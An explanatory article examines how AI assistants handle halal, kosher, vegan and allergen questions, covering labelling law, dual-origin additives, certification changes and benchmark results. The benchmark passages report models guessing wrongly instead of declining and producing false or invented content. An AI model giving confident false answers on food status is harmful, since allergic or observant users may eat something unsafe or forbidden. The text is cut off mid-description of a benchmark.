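# How AI assistants should answer questions about halal, kosher, vegan and allergen status

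## What are people asking when they ask whether something is halal, kosher, vegan or allergen-free?

Halal food is food that Islamic law permits, and kosher food is food that Jewish law permits. Vegan food has no ingredients from animals. Allergen-free food doesn't contain a particular substance, such as milk or peanut, that makes an allergic person ill. Many people eat only food that fits one of these descriptions, and some now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether a food does. These assistants are chat programs that run on language models, which learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. For example, a shopper might photograph a packet, type "can I eat this?", and decide whether to buy it based on the answer.

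Someone who asks one of these status questions wants to know whether a food, product or restaurant meets the rules of an observance or is free of an allergen. An observance is a religious or ethical rule that a person has committed to keep, such as eating only kosher food. The four descriptions differ considerably in who sets the rule and in whether the law defines the word for use on labels.

### Who defines the four words

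The nearest thing to an international definition of halal is in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *General Guidelines for Use of the Term "Halal"* (1997), an advisory text from the food standards body of the UN's FAO and WHO. Under it, halal food contains nothing unlawful under Islamic law, has had no contact with unlawful food, and is made with equipment free of anything unlawful. Unlawful sources include pigs, carnivorous animals, blood, alcoholic drinks and land animals not slaughtered in the Islamic manner, and additives derived from these are unlawful too. A factory may handle both halal and non-halal food if it keeps them apart or cleans shared equipment according to Islamic requirements. The Commission accepted that Islamic schools of law differ somewhat over which animals are lawful and over the act of slaughter. It also left each government to decide how to use the text, so what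 a halal label guarantees depends partly on the country.

The kosher rules come from the Bible, the Talmud and later codes of Jewish law. Luban's *What Is Kosher?* outlines them for OU Kosher, an American certifying body. Certifying bodies inspect products or premises against a set of rules and license a mark. The kosher rules forbid pork, rabbit, shellfish, catfish and most insects. They also require a prescribed method of slaughter for permitted animals and birds, and forbid making or eating meat and dairy together. Because of that separation, a kosher product also belongs to a category. *What Does Dairy Equipment (DE) Mean?*, from the Canadian certifying body COR, lists the main categories as meat, dairy and pareve, which is neither. The rules also cover ingredients of ingredients and shared equipment. Luban gives the examples of a breakfast cereal that isn't kosher because its raisins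 are coated with an animal-based glycerin, and potato chips that aren't kosher because their frying oil went through equipment also used for tallow.

New York State once defined kosher by Orthodox requirements. A delicatessen supervised by a Conservative rabbi sued, and the courts struck the definition down because it made state officials apply the standards of one branch of Judaism. The law that replaced it in 2004 leaves the word undefined but requires sellers to label kosher food and disclose who certifies it, so shoppers can find out who vouches for the food, though the state itself does not. A federal appeals court upheld the new law in *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Hooker* (Droney, 2012). According to the Jewish news agency JTA, the trial judge had reasoned that the state may protect buyers from fraud but cannot define kosher because "that is a matter of religious law".

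Vegans have no body like a rabbinate to rule on what they may eat. The best-known standard in Britain belongs to a charity, The Vegan Society, whose *Allergen vs Vegan Labelling* lists the conditions for its trademark: no animal ingredients, no animal testing by the company or on its behalf, and as little contamination from animal products as possible. Legislators have mostly not defined the word "vegan". The Food Standards Agency's *Vegan food and allergens* says that UK food law does not define it. Mangels (2024), in *What Does "Dairy-Free" Mean on a Food Label?*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not define it either, but does require vegan claims to be truthful. The European Union had no binding definition in 2021, when FoodDrinkEurope's *Joint statement* asked for one, although a 2011 regulation had required the European Commission to supply it.

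"Allergen-free" means little until somebody names the allergen. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Food Allergens* (2025) lists nine major ones (milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and sesame) and notes that people have reported reactions to more than 160 other foods. The British list has fourteen, including celery, mustard and lupin. What a person can safely eat depends on their own allergies, and the law governs only what manufacturers must disclose. In the United States, manufacturers must declare any major allergen they add to packaged food. They need not declare one that gets in through cross-contact, the unintended transfer of an allergen or a forbidden food through shared equipment or handling, and "may contain" warnings are voluntary. No US regulation sets specific conditions for a "milk-free" claim, but the FDA expects a product with that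 claim to contain no milk allergen, not even unintended traces. Britain's Food Standards Agency goes further and describes "free-from" as a guarantee.

Similar terms can be misleading. A US regulation allows "non-dairy" creamer to contain casein, a milk protein. *Dairy-Free and Non-Dairy*, by FARRP, a food allergy research programme at the University of Nebraska, reports that many people in the food industry consider that regulation ludicrous.

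### The rule, the ingredient and the product

Someone who asks "is this kosher?" usually needs to know three things, each of which requires different evidence: what the rule is, what the ingredients generally are, and whether this particular product or restaurant complies today.

"May I eat a biscuit made on dairy equipment together with meat?" is a question about the rule. The answer lies in religious texts and in qualified religious authorities' rulings on what the law requires, so a factory visit would not settle it. It also depends on who is asking. OU Kosher's *Demystifying OU-D* covers food that has no dairy ingredients but is made on equipment also used for dairy, without the ritual purging that would remove the equipment's dairy status. Sephardic Jews treat such food as pareve (neither meat nor dairy). Ashkenazi Jews do not eat it together with meat, though they may eat it immediately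 after meat. Jewish Action's *KosherKopy* traces this centuries-old disagreement to the Shulchan Aruch, a code of Jewish law, and to the Rema, whose rulings Ashkenazi Jews follow.

"What is E471?" is a question about an ingredient. It can be answered from food chemistry, and the answer stays true for years. E471 is the additive code for mono- and diglycerides of fatty acids, an emulsifier that keeps fat and water mixed. Manufacturers can make it from plant or animal fat. *Halal-NeSyNet* (Fauzan, Nursyifa and Surya, 2026) lists glycerol, gelatine and the amino acid L-cysteine as other dual-origin ingredients, whose names don't show which kind of source the maker used. Carmine, the red colouring E120, is simpler. It comes from insects, and the paper's rules treat it as forbidden wherever it appears.

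To answer "Is the packet I bought this morning halal?", someone needs facts about one factory, such as which supplier sold it the emulsifier, what else ran on the line, and whether the recipe has changed since spring. Some of these facts can be learned only by checking at the factory. In *The Mashgiach's Algorithm* (a mashgiach is a kosher supervisor), published in Jewish Action, Rabbi Gavriel Price of OU Kosher describes a field representative who was preparing to oversee a run of hard candy. The OU office had already reviewed the ingredients, including the sugar, and the equipment had been ritually purged. The representative asked an AI system how candy makers save money on sugar, and it suggested, among other things, that they recover it from faulty batches. So he asked the plant manager how the plant recovered its sugar. The plant had equipment for this, and the faulty candy had been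 dairy, so the recovered sugar was dairy too. The AI system supplied useful general knowledge about the industry, but it took a person at the plant to establish what this plant did.

Facts about a product also go out of date. OU Kosher tells consumers that some Oreo cookies with its dairy mark contain no dairy and are only made on dairy equipment. It advises them to check regularly, because the manufacturer could add dairy at any time without changing the mark. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises people with allergies to read the label at every purchase for the same reason. Restaurant food may have no label, since the US allergen labelling rules do not cover a sandwich that staff wrap to order.

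### Where an assistant gets its answer

An assistant can answer from training, from a web search or from a photograph, and often mixes them in one reply.

Training gives the model a general memory of text written before a cut-off date. That memory covers rules and ingredients fairly well, because religious authorities, certifying bodies and food chemists have published a great deal about both. It is a poor basis for answering questions about a particular product, because the model may have learned from pages about an older recipe or a version sold in another country, and it has no record of when the manufacturer changed supplier.

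An assistant that searches the web writes its answer from pages it fetches when the question is asked. It can therefore find current evidence about a product, such as the list of certified products on OU Kosher's website, which Price describes as the most up to date. But it may also find a forum post or a shop's description, and the answer's reliability depends on the page used. Price warns colleagues against quoting AI responses without verifying the source.

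A photograph of the packet lets the assistant answer about the specific product, but the assistant must work out which of the printed words belong together. Fauzan and colleagues studied a mistake that is easy to make at this step. In the declaration "bakery shortening (certified plant-based palm oil), emulsifier: E471", "plant-based" describes the shortening and leaves the emulsifier's origin open, but a program that only checks which words occur will clear the whole product. On their benchmark of 3,199 ingredient lists, simple classifiers of this kind wrongly passed doubtful or forbidden products as halal at rates of 13 to 22 per cent, with overall accuracy around 86 per cent. Systems that were also given the links between qualifiers and ingredients reached 96 to 97 per cent accuracy.

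Those figures are not error rates for AI assistants. The classifiers that failed are far cruder than current language models. The researchers also generated nine in ten of the lists from templates and took the correct answers from their own rule base, which no certifying body had audited. The study does isolate the trap, but even a perfect reading of the label reveals only what the manufacturer chose or was required to print.

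### One packet, four answers

A Muslim, an observant Jew, a vegan and a person with a milk allergy might each ask an assistant whether they can eat the same packet of biscuits. The ingredient list includes vegetable shortening, E471 and natural flavouring, and is followed by the warning "may contain milk". The packet has no certifying body's mark.

The Muslim can disregard the milk, which is lawful, but not the E471. "Vegetable" describes only the shortening, so the emulsifier could come from palm oil, lard or beef fat. Beef fat would also be unlawful unless the animal was slaughtered according to Islamic law. Fauzan and colleagues class a product like this as mushbooh, the term in Islamic food law for food that is doubtful because the facts needed to call it halal or forbidden are missing. The packet doesn't state the source of the flavouring either, so it supports neither a yes nor a flat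 no.

An observant Jew needs to know whether the biscuits are kosher at all and whether they are dairy. The first question remains open because of the E471 and because the packet gives no information about the ovens. The milk warning doesn't settle the second. When a consumer asked OU Kosher about crackers that carried its pareve mark but whose label mentioned a factory that also processes dairy, OU Kosher replied that they were still pareve. It explained that such warnings are for people with severe allergies, and that Jewish law disregards any stray milk because there would be too little to affect the taste. But OU Kosher had certified those crackers, and nobody has certified the biscuits. Their flavouring is also a concern, because natural flavourings may include dairy. One part in sixty is generally little enough to disregard, but a flavouring counts in smaller amounts because people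 can taste it. According to an Atlanta Kosher Commission notice in Kosher Quest's *From The AKC*, even a "vegan" label would not settle the dairy question.

Like the Muslim, the vegan needs to know the source of the E471, but fat from a properly slaughtered cow would satisfy the Muslim and rule the biscuits out for the vegan. The milk warning matters less than a newcomer might expect. The Vegan Society lets its trademark appear beside "may contain milk" if the manufacturer has managed the risk, and the Food and Drink Federation's *FDF guidance allergen free and vegan claims* quotes a joint position of industry and vegetarian groups that unintended traces should not rule out a vegan label if production was careful. Some vegans will want to be stricter, and no law requires them to accept such traces.

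Different details matter for someone with a milk allergy. Milk protein causes the reaction, so it doesn't matter whether the emulsifier came from palm oil or lard. The flavouring also matters less, at least under US rules, because manufacturers must declare any milk protein in it. That leaves the "may contain milk" warning, which makes the answer no, although the packet doesn't show how large the risk is. Practice varies widely between products and countries, and many countries do not regulate these warnings, according to VAN's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance* (2026). This may improve. The Codex Commission adopted international guidelines on the warnings in July 2026, according to Henderson's *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49* (2026), and the Kerry Health and Nutrition Institute explains that manufacturers should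 print the warning only when the unintended allergen exceeds a set action level. Until manufacturers follow that rule, the same warning can mean a serious risk or a negligible one.

Food that suits one of these four groups may not suit another, though people sometimes assume it does. In a Food Standards Agency survey, only 53 per cent of respondents with a food hypersensitivity knew that vegan products might be unsuitable for them because of cross-contamination.

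Suppose the assistant tells all four that the biscuits look fine, since the ingredients include no pork and no milk. Each of them has then received a false yes, meaning the assistant has called something allowed or safe when it is not, or when nobody has established that it is. None of them can detect this by taste, since an emulsifier made from lard does not taste of pork. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Food Labeling* describes 13 dark chocolate products with a "dairy free" claim in which laboratory tests found dairy. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula can soon see whether it works, but the person with the allergy may learn of the mistake through a reaction, and the other three will most likely never learn of it. People also seldom have time to catch the error, because they ask in a shop aisle or at a table and then eat.

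## Why can an ingredient list not always settle the question?

Food law mainly requires manufacturers to list what they put into a product. They rarely have to state which plant or animal an additive came from, which substances they used during processing, or what else they made on the same equipment. Those facts often determine whether a food is halal or kosher, and sometimes whether it is vegan.

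### Ingredients with more than one possible source

E471, the emulsifier in the biscuits above, can come from palm oil or from lard because the chemistry works with either. A fat molecule consists of three fatty acids attached to glycerol, a syrupy alcohol. *Re‐evaluation of mono‐ and di‐glycerides of fatty acids (E 471)* (Younes, Aggett and colleagues, 2017), a safety review for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes two main ways of making E471. Manufacturers either heat a fat or oil with extra glycerol, so that most molecules end up with only one or two fatty acids, or split the fat into its parts and join the loose fatty acids to glycerol. Suitable raw materials include palm, soya, rapeseed and sunflower oil, tallow and lard, and a manufacturer may blend several. Testing the finished food is little help because the available methods cannot distinguish added E471 from the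 mono- and diglycerides that occur in food naturally.

Glycerol is also a food additive, E422, which keeps food moist. Producers obtain it by splitting fats, and biodiesel plants produce it as a by-product. *Follow‐up of the re‐evaluation of glycerol (E 422) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2022) reports that two European trade associations told EFSA that producers make E422 only from vegetable oils and fats. The legal definition did not include that limit, and EFSA's experts recommended that the European Commission consider adding it. Glycerol made in Europe is therefore likely to come from a vegetable source. But the associations could not confirm the source of glycerol made elsewhere, and the cereal raisins mentioned earlier were coated with animal-based glycerin.

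Conventional gelatine always comes from an animal, so a vegan can refuse it on the name alone. But the name doesn't identify the species. Manufacturers extract gelatine from the collagen in skins and bones, mostly those of pigs and cattle and sometimes those of fish. A Muslim or an observant Jew needs to know the species and, if the animal was a cow, how it was slaughtered. Someone with a fish allergy also has a reason to ask about the species.

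Bakers use L-cysteine (E920) to soften dough. An EFSA opinion on animal feed, *Safety and efficacy of the feed additives l‐cysteine and l‐cysteine hydrochloride*, lists three ways of producing it: chemical synthesis, fermentation, and the breakdown of proteins, including the keratin in feathers. A vegan would refuse L-cysteine made from feathers and could accept the synthetic kind, but both have the same name on a label.

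Rennet, the enzyme preparation that curdles milk for cheese, traditionally came from the stomachs of calves, but many cheesemakers now use enzymes from moulds or other microorganisms. The source matters to Muslims but not to vegans, who already avoid the cheese because it contains milk. For observant Jews, even microbial rennet isn't enough. Jewish law requires a kosher supervisor to oversee cheese production, as Rabbi Gavriel Price of OU Kosher notes in Jewish Action, and an ingredient list doesn't show whether one was present.

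Ingredients whose status depends on their source are common. The rule base in Fauzan and colleagues' halal study covers 50 additive codes, of which 18 are permitted, 3 are forbidden and 29 are doubtful unless the label gives an acceptable source. The study describes these rules as one conservative policy, so another authority might classify some of the additives differently.

### Which words a qualifier covers

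An ingredient list may give the source of one ingredient and omit the source of another. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, a manufacturer that lists "vegetable fats" must name the plants they came from, but for an additive it need only print the function and either the name or the E number. So when a label describes the shortening as "certified plant-based" and then lists E471 with no source, a shopper cannot assume the company would have said so if the emulsifier came from animals.

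The same rules don't always require a label to show that an ingredient was made from animal fat. A manufacturer that adds refined lard as a fat must list it as animal fat or identify pig as the source. But if a supplier first turns the lard into an emulsifier, the manufacturer need only list "emulsifier: E471".

A qualifier applies only up to the next comma or semicolon outside its brackets. "Emulsifier: E471 (vegetable)" would therefore mean that the E471 came from plants, and "emulsifier: E471 (from pork fat)" would mean that it came from pigs. A "suitable for vegans" claim on the packet covers every ingredient, including the emulsifier. Under Fauzan and colleagues' rules, such a claim resolves a dual-origin ingredient, provided nothing forbidden appears in the list. A Muslim could reasonably take it as good evidence that the E471 isn't lard. It would give no information about the equipment,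 and it wouldn't make the biscuits kosher.

### What the manufacturer may leave out

Some substances used to make a food do not appear on its ingredient list. *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* lets manufacturers omit processing aids, which serve a purpose only during production, even if some residue remains in the finished food. They may also omit additives that came in with another ingredient and no longer have a function, and carriers that suppliers use to dissolve or dilute other substances.

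A bread label can legally list only flour, water, yeast and salt even if the bakery greased its pans with oil. Jewish Action's *When “Obviously Kosher” Isn’t*, a question-and-answer article on OU Kosher's policies, explains that the FDA treats this oil as a processing aid, so it doesn't have to appear on the label.

The European rules also allow a manufacturer to print just "flavouring", although the flavouring's carrier may be alcohol or glycerol. Someone who avoids alcohol for religious reasons can't tell from the list whether the flavouring contains it. Herb and spice mixtures that make up less than 2 per cent of the product don't need their own ingredient lists either, although any additives in them that still have a function must be listed.

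Brewers and winemakers have long used isinglass, which comes from fish swim bladders, to clear their drinks. Food Standards Australia New Zealand's *Allergen labelling exemptions* confirms that producers there need not declare fish when they use isinglass this way. An older Welsh rule, *Content to be inserted as Schedule A1 to the Food Labelling Regulations* (2008), contained the same exemption and another for fish gelatine used as a carrier for vitamins. A vegan could therefore read a wine's entire label without learning that the winemaker had used a fish product.

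Isinglass is unusual, because allergens normally get stricter treatment. FSAI, the Irish food safety regulator, explains that manufacturers must always declare additives, processing aids and similar substances made from allergenic ingredients. So a processing aid made from milk has to appear on an Irish label, while one made from pork does not have to. Ingredient lists are therefore more useful to people with allergies than to people who follow religious or ethical rules.

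### Equipment and reused material

Even a complete ingredient list doesn't show what happens inside the factory. In the hard candy case described earlier, the sugar recovered from dairy candy would have appeared on the list as "sugar", but OU Kosher had the finished product labelled as dairy.

Price describes a second case, at a company that made OU-certified grain vinegar on one line and non-kosher red wine vinegar on another. The lines seemed entirely separate, but environmental rules required the company to capture the vapours that escaped during production. It disposed of them by diluting them with water and adding the mixture to the grain vinegar. Wine and its products have to meet kosher requirements that grain vinegar does not, so OU Kosher made the company rebuild the system. Price spent years afterwards reminding colleagues to check vapour recovery wherever a plant makes both kinds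 of vinegar. Neither a shopper nor an assistant reading the label would have had reason to suspect a problem, since the vapour added nothing that an ingredient list would name.

Shared equipment can change a product's status even when its ingredients stay the same. Mid-Day Squares' *Our official statement on Kosher certification* announces that the company's snack bars would lose their certification on 2 April 2026. The company makes all its bars on one production line, and it could not find a kosher version of one ingredient for a new flavour. Ordinary cleaning between flavours would not have been enough, and the company considered ritual purging between production runs impractical. The existing flavours therefore lost their certification too, although their recipes stayed the same and their ingredient lists would not have shown the change.

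A product correctly labelled as plant-based may still not be kosher. According to Jewish Action, all-vegetable shortening may come from a factory that also processes animal fats, which can compromise its kosher status. The magazine permits plain black coffee in a paper cup from an uncertified shop, but warns that the wand used to froth milk for a latte may also have touched non-kosher drinks. Halal rules also take equipment into account, while a vegan may be content if the coffee contains oat milk.

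### Old recipes, lapsed certificates and new standards

Any of these facts can change between one production run and the next. Eidlitz (2025), in *From Rabbi Eidlitz*, relayed an alert from the Chicago Rabbinical Council, a certifying body, that it no longer certified Selah Beverages' drinks. Bottles produced before 26 September 2025 carried its logo correctly. A shopper who found a bottle with the logo that autumn therefore needed to know its production date, which a photograph of the front label might not show. Similarly, K-COR's *KosherGram* (2025), a bulletin from a kosher council in Detroit, reported that Crepini egg wraps were still certified if their lot code was 300630 or lower.

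Product changes can also make a previously forbidden food allowed. OU Kosher's *Consumer News* reports that Skittles became certified after years of requests from kosher consumers. K-COR's *Kosher Alerts* (2026) reports that Snapple Fruit Punch is in the middle of such a change. The new version contains no grape juice and carries a kosher symbol, and the council tells shoppers to check each bottle. An assistant that relied on the old recipe would wrongly call the new version forbidden.

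The kosher standard for a drink can change even when the drink doesn't. Kosher agencies used to accept unflavoured beer without certification because brewers made it from water, barley, hops and yeast. OU Kosher's *OU Beer Policy for Food Service* (2025) ended this practice for OU-certified restaurants and events, which since 1 January 2026 may serve only beer with reliable kosher certification. Craft beers need a symbol or a letter, but many national brands remain acceptable without a symbol because they already have kosher oversight. The agencies OK and Star-K joined the policy. According to Jewish Action, the policy was introduced because inspectors have found oyster broth, clam juice, wine and milk products in breweries, and because brewers often use the same vats for several recipes. Brewers clean the vats between recipes but don't purge them ritually.

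OU Kosher addressed its letter on this policy to food service proprietors and their supervisors, and set no rule for private homes. YeahThatsKosher's *Warning*, a post on a kosher travel site, goes further, describing the policy as changing the status of unflavoured beer "across the board", including beer that people drink at home. But the concern about shared vats applies wherever someone drinks the beer, and OK's letter was worded more broadly than OU Kosher's. The Forward quotes it as ending "our old policy of accepting beer as free of kashrus concerns".

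The Forward also reported that Dos Equis was missing from the agencies' list of certified beers. If a user asks whether Dos Equis is kosher, an assistant that finds the beer still missing can say that OU-certified restaurants may not serve it. The assistant should not present the OU policy as a ban on drinking the beer at home, since that is a question for the user's rabbi.

### One brand, several factories

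Products with the same name can differ in kosher supervision. K-COR warned in a 2026 alert that small cans of Bumble Bee light tuna sold individually come from a plant without kosher supervision, unlike those sold in three-packs. The fish, brand and can size are the same, so an assistant that knows only "Bumble Bee light tuna in water" can't tell the two apart.

Differences between countries cause the same kind of error. A company may use beef gelatine for one market and pork gelatine for another, or buy its emulsifier from different suppliers. Certification may also reach markets at different times. When the chocolate brand Feastables became certified, OU Kosher announced on its news page that the worldwide rollout of the kosher products would take several months. During that time, uncertified stock could remain on sale in one place after the certified bars had arrived in another. An ingredient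 list from a company's American website is therefore weak evidence about a packet in a British or Malaysian shop.

### Vegan labels and allergen labels

An accurate label can also mislead someone who needs it for a different purpose. The UK government's guide *Vegan food labelling* explains that a vegan claim means the maker did not intentionally use ingredients of animal origin. The guide adds that the label "does not guarantee that the product contains no ingredients of animal origin", because other foods in the same factory may contaminate the product. Many vegans accept such traces, but a person with a milk allergy can react to them. The Food Standards Agency tells people allergic to milk, eggs, fish, crustaceans or molluscs never to assume that vegan food is safe for them.

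A food can contain milk even if its ingredient list doesn't mention it, because Irish manufacturers, like American ones, don't have to declare milk that gets in by accident, as the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) pointed out in September 2020. The amounts aren't always tiny. Ingredients Network, a trade publication, reported that a British public laboratory service had found noticeable levels of milk or egg in truffles, pizza, pecan pie, vegetable curry and brownies sold as vegan or plant-based.

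Allergen labels are just as unreliable as a guide to vegan, halal or kosher food. *Allergen labelling laws*, a summary of the British rules by the seafood industry body Seafish, lists fourteen allergens, including milk, eggs, fish, crustaceans and molluscs, but not pork, beef, honey or insects. A sweet made with pork gelatine and coloured with carmine could truthfully be labelled free from all fourteen. If a user asks whether such a sweet is vegan and the assistant finds only a "free from milk and egg" claim, the assistant still doesn't know whether the sweet contains other animal ingredients.

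### When the list is enough

An ingredient list can rule a food out far more easily than it can confirm that the food is acceptable, because one forbidden ingredient is enough for a no, while a yes depends on all the ingredients and often on the equipment too. If the list includes pork fat, an assistant can tell a Muslim, an observant Jew or a vegan no without asking about the factory or the date. Listed milk also rules a food out for a vegan or someone with a milk allergy. Carmine rules a food out for vegans and under the usual kosher rules. Fauzan and colleagues treat it as forbidden for Muslims as well, but some Muslim authorities permit it, so an assistant should say whose rule it is applying.

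Even a "no" answer requires careful reading, because a forbidden word may be part of the name of a permitted food. Fauzan and colleagues had to write exceptions for ginger beer, imitation bacon and wine vinegar, which a simple search for "beer", "bacon" and "wine" would have rejected. An exception for one observance may not apply to another. Fauzan and colleagues allow wine vinegar in their halal rules, but wine vinegar made the vapours at Price's factory a kosher problem.

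An assistant can give a firm yes for some very simple foods. *Decision Tree of Materials*, a study of halal certification in small bakeries, treats unprocessed plants such as fresh pineapple and potatoes as halal without further checks, but treats margarine, strawberry jam and even wheat flour as needing investigation by the baker because of processing and additives. Kosher authorities can be less strict about flour. K-COR reports that OU Kosher has confirmed that Arrowhead Mills flours and grains with nothing added contain no dairy and may be eaten with meat, even when the packet carries the OU's dairy mark.

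## How well do AI assistants answer such questions now?

A limited search of research preprints found no direct test of how well AI assistants answer questions about halal, kosher or vegan status. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, so one may exist. A direct test would ask several assistants about a few hundred named products and restaurants, then check each reply against the certifying body's current records or, for allergens, the manufacturer's.

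Researchers have tested related abilities by asking models about Islamic law, putting moral dilemmas to them on behalf of religious users, grading their dietary advice, and having them recommend products to people with skin allergies. Most of the models tested are older than the ones people use in December 2026, some by about three years.

Two studies with "halal" in their names are less relevant to this question than they sound. One is the classifier study by Fauzan and colleagues, described earlier. The other, *HalalBench* (Arief, 2026), tested four text-recognition programs, which turn a photograph of a packet into words that a halal-scanning app can look up. On 36 images of food packaging, the best program matched only about a quarter of the ingredient names exactly, and none of the four matched a single ingredient on the two Japanese packets. Small print was the most common cause of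 failure. Arief, who works on such an app, points out that the app doesn't flag these errors. If the program reads "gelatin" as "Gelaton", the app finds no match in its list and ignores the ingredient. Current assistants read images with their own models, so these scores don't measure how well assistants read packets, but the photographs people send them have the same small print, glare and curved surfaces.

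### Questions of religious law

Whether a food is halal depends partly on which rules a Muslim follows. The four main schools of Sunni law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, agree on much but differ on some rulings. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can give the ruling of a named school. Their test set, FiqhQA, has 120 questions in English and Arabic, with a separate answer for each school, making 960 question-answer pairs. The questions cover prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, almsgiving, and pilgrimage, but not food.

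One question is about funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe it, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. A model that has learned only one position will mislead followers of the two schools that hold the other.

The correct answers come from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, an established reference work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafted the questions from the encyclopedia's text, and native Arabic speakers checked them. GPT-4o also graded the replies as fully correct, partly correct or wrong, although it was one of the six models being tested. Human graders rechecked a tenth of the replies and agreed with GPT-4o's grades fairly well in English and less well in Arabic.

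GPT-4o had the best overall results, but in English it answered only 46 per cent of the questions fully correctly, 38 per cent partly correctly and 17 per cent wrongly. In Arabic it was fully correct on 28 per cent and wrong on 19 per cent, so most of the decline was from fully to partly correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fully correct on 41 per cent in English and 26 per cent in Arabic. Fanar, a much smaller Arabic-English model, was fully correct on 37 per cent in English and 28 per cent in Arabic. The other three models, all small, were fully correct on at most 24 per cent in English and 9 per cent in Arabic. The weak Arabic results surprised the researchers, since the questions and their source were originally in Arabic.

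The 46 per cent may be slightly too low, because the grader sometimes marked a reply as only partly correct for adding relevant information that the reference answer lacked. Accuracy also varied by school. GPT-4o was fully correct on 56 per cent of the English questions for the Hanafi school but only 37 per cent for the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. If so, a Maliki who asks about food may also get worse answers, but FiqhQA cannot confirm this.

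*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without web search. An expert in Islamic law drew the material from 38 legal texts of seven Sunni and Shi'i schools. The texts cover contracts, family law, property, crime and finance. Of the 718 items, 509 test simple recall, such as who wrote a certain book or whether it discusses a certain concept, so the benchmark is less relevant to a shopper's question than its size suggests.

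GPT-5 did best, with about 68 per cent of its answers correct, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 66 per cent. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 31 per cent correctly. About a fifth of the answers from the top two models contained something false or invented.

In these results, the models were much better at explaining the reason behind a rule than at listing its conditions. GPT-5 was correct on 78 per cent of the questions about a ruling's rationale, but on only 47 per cent of those that asked for the conditions of, say, a valid contract. Halal and kosher answers often depend on an exact condition, such as how much of a flavouring is too little to count, so a fluent explanation of why a rule exists is weak evidence that the model has the rule right.

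*A Benchmark Dataset with Larger Context for Non-Factoid Question Answering* (Qamar, Latif and Latif, 2024), an older test, contains the closest thing to a halal food question in this research. The questioner's relative had ordered pizza from a takeaway whose chicken was rumoured to be "dodgy", and a slice had touched the questioner's home-cooked bread. The questioner asked whether the bread was now forbidden. The researchers put this to four small models they had trained on Islamic texts and got four different answers. The first was that all the food was halal; the second, that the pizza was forbidden and the questioner should repent; the third, that the food was forbidden if the rumour was true; and the fourth, that it was allowed but better avoided. Those models are far weaker than any current assistant, and a single question proves little. But this one is a realistic example of what people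 ask, because it combines a rule about contact with a fact about the chicken that nobody in the conversation knows.

### How often models say that they don't know

When the facts are missing, a good answer may be to abstain from saying yes or no. Atif and colleagues tested abstention on a tenth of their questions, 48 per language for each model. Their prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail for a wrong answer. A stricter version added more warnings.

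The results varied greatly with the language. Under the milder prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 per cent of the Arabic questions, answered 9 per cent correctly and got 1 per cent wrong. On the English versions, it declined 20 per cent and got about 40 per cent wrong. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45 per cent wrong, while Fanar declined a quarter and got 48 per cent wrong.

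The stricter prompt did not reliably make the models more careful. In Arabic, Gemini again declined 90 per cent of the questions and Fanar 84 per cent, but GPT-4o declined only 38 per cent and got 30 per cent wrong. In English, GPT-4o and Gemini became more cautious, but Fanar declined just 4 per cent, fewer than under the milder prompt, and got 54 per cent wrong.

Differences in knowledge cannot explain swings this large. In the main test, where the prompt did not invite models to decline, Gemini was entirely wrong on 23 per cent of the Arabic questions and 16 per cent of the English ones. That seven-point gap is much smaller than the seventy-point gap in refusals. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but someone who asked Gemini in Arabic would have received almost no answers, while asking the same things in English would have produced many wrong ones.

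Elmahjub and colleagues found very few refusals across their whole benchmark. GPT-5 declined about 0.1 per cent of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.7 per cent. Claude declined 27 per cent of the questions about whether an author cites another jurist, and whom, which was sensible because it also gave the fewest correct answers on this task. These low rates are probably closer to everyday use than FiqhQA's high ones, because FiqhQA's prompts threatened the assistant with jail, which few people do when they ask about food.

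Newer models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this share at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, which may account for part of the difference.

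These figures are not overall error rates, and a model that guesses often may also know more. Suppose that two models each lack the answer to 40 questions out of 100. The one that guesses on 59 per cent of those questions will give about 24 wrong answers, and the one that guesses on 4 per cent will give one or two. A person with a milk allergy would be much safer with the second model if it behaves the same way on questions about food, but general knowledge questions cannot show whether it does.

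### What difference the user's words make

Someone who types "can I eat this?" may not mention that they keep kosher. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's advice improves when it is told the user's faith. The researchers tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on 555 moral dilemmas from eight traditions, including Sunni Islam, Judaism, Catholicism and a secular one for comparison. The dilemmas, which the researchers wrote, are personal decisions, such as whether to miss Friday prayer for a work meeting. They excluded quiz questions and questions about doctrine, so the benchmark does not test whether models know facts about products.

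Each dilemma comes in three conditions. In the first, the model sees only the dilemma and has to guess the user's faith, if it considers faith at all. In the second, one added line identifies the user as, for example, a practising Muslim who wants to live by their faith. In the third, the model gets a guide to how a good adviser in that tradition would respond. After the first reply, the user pushes back once, for instance by insisting that everyone says it's fine or by asking the model to leave religion out of it.

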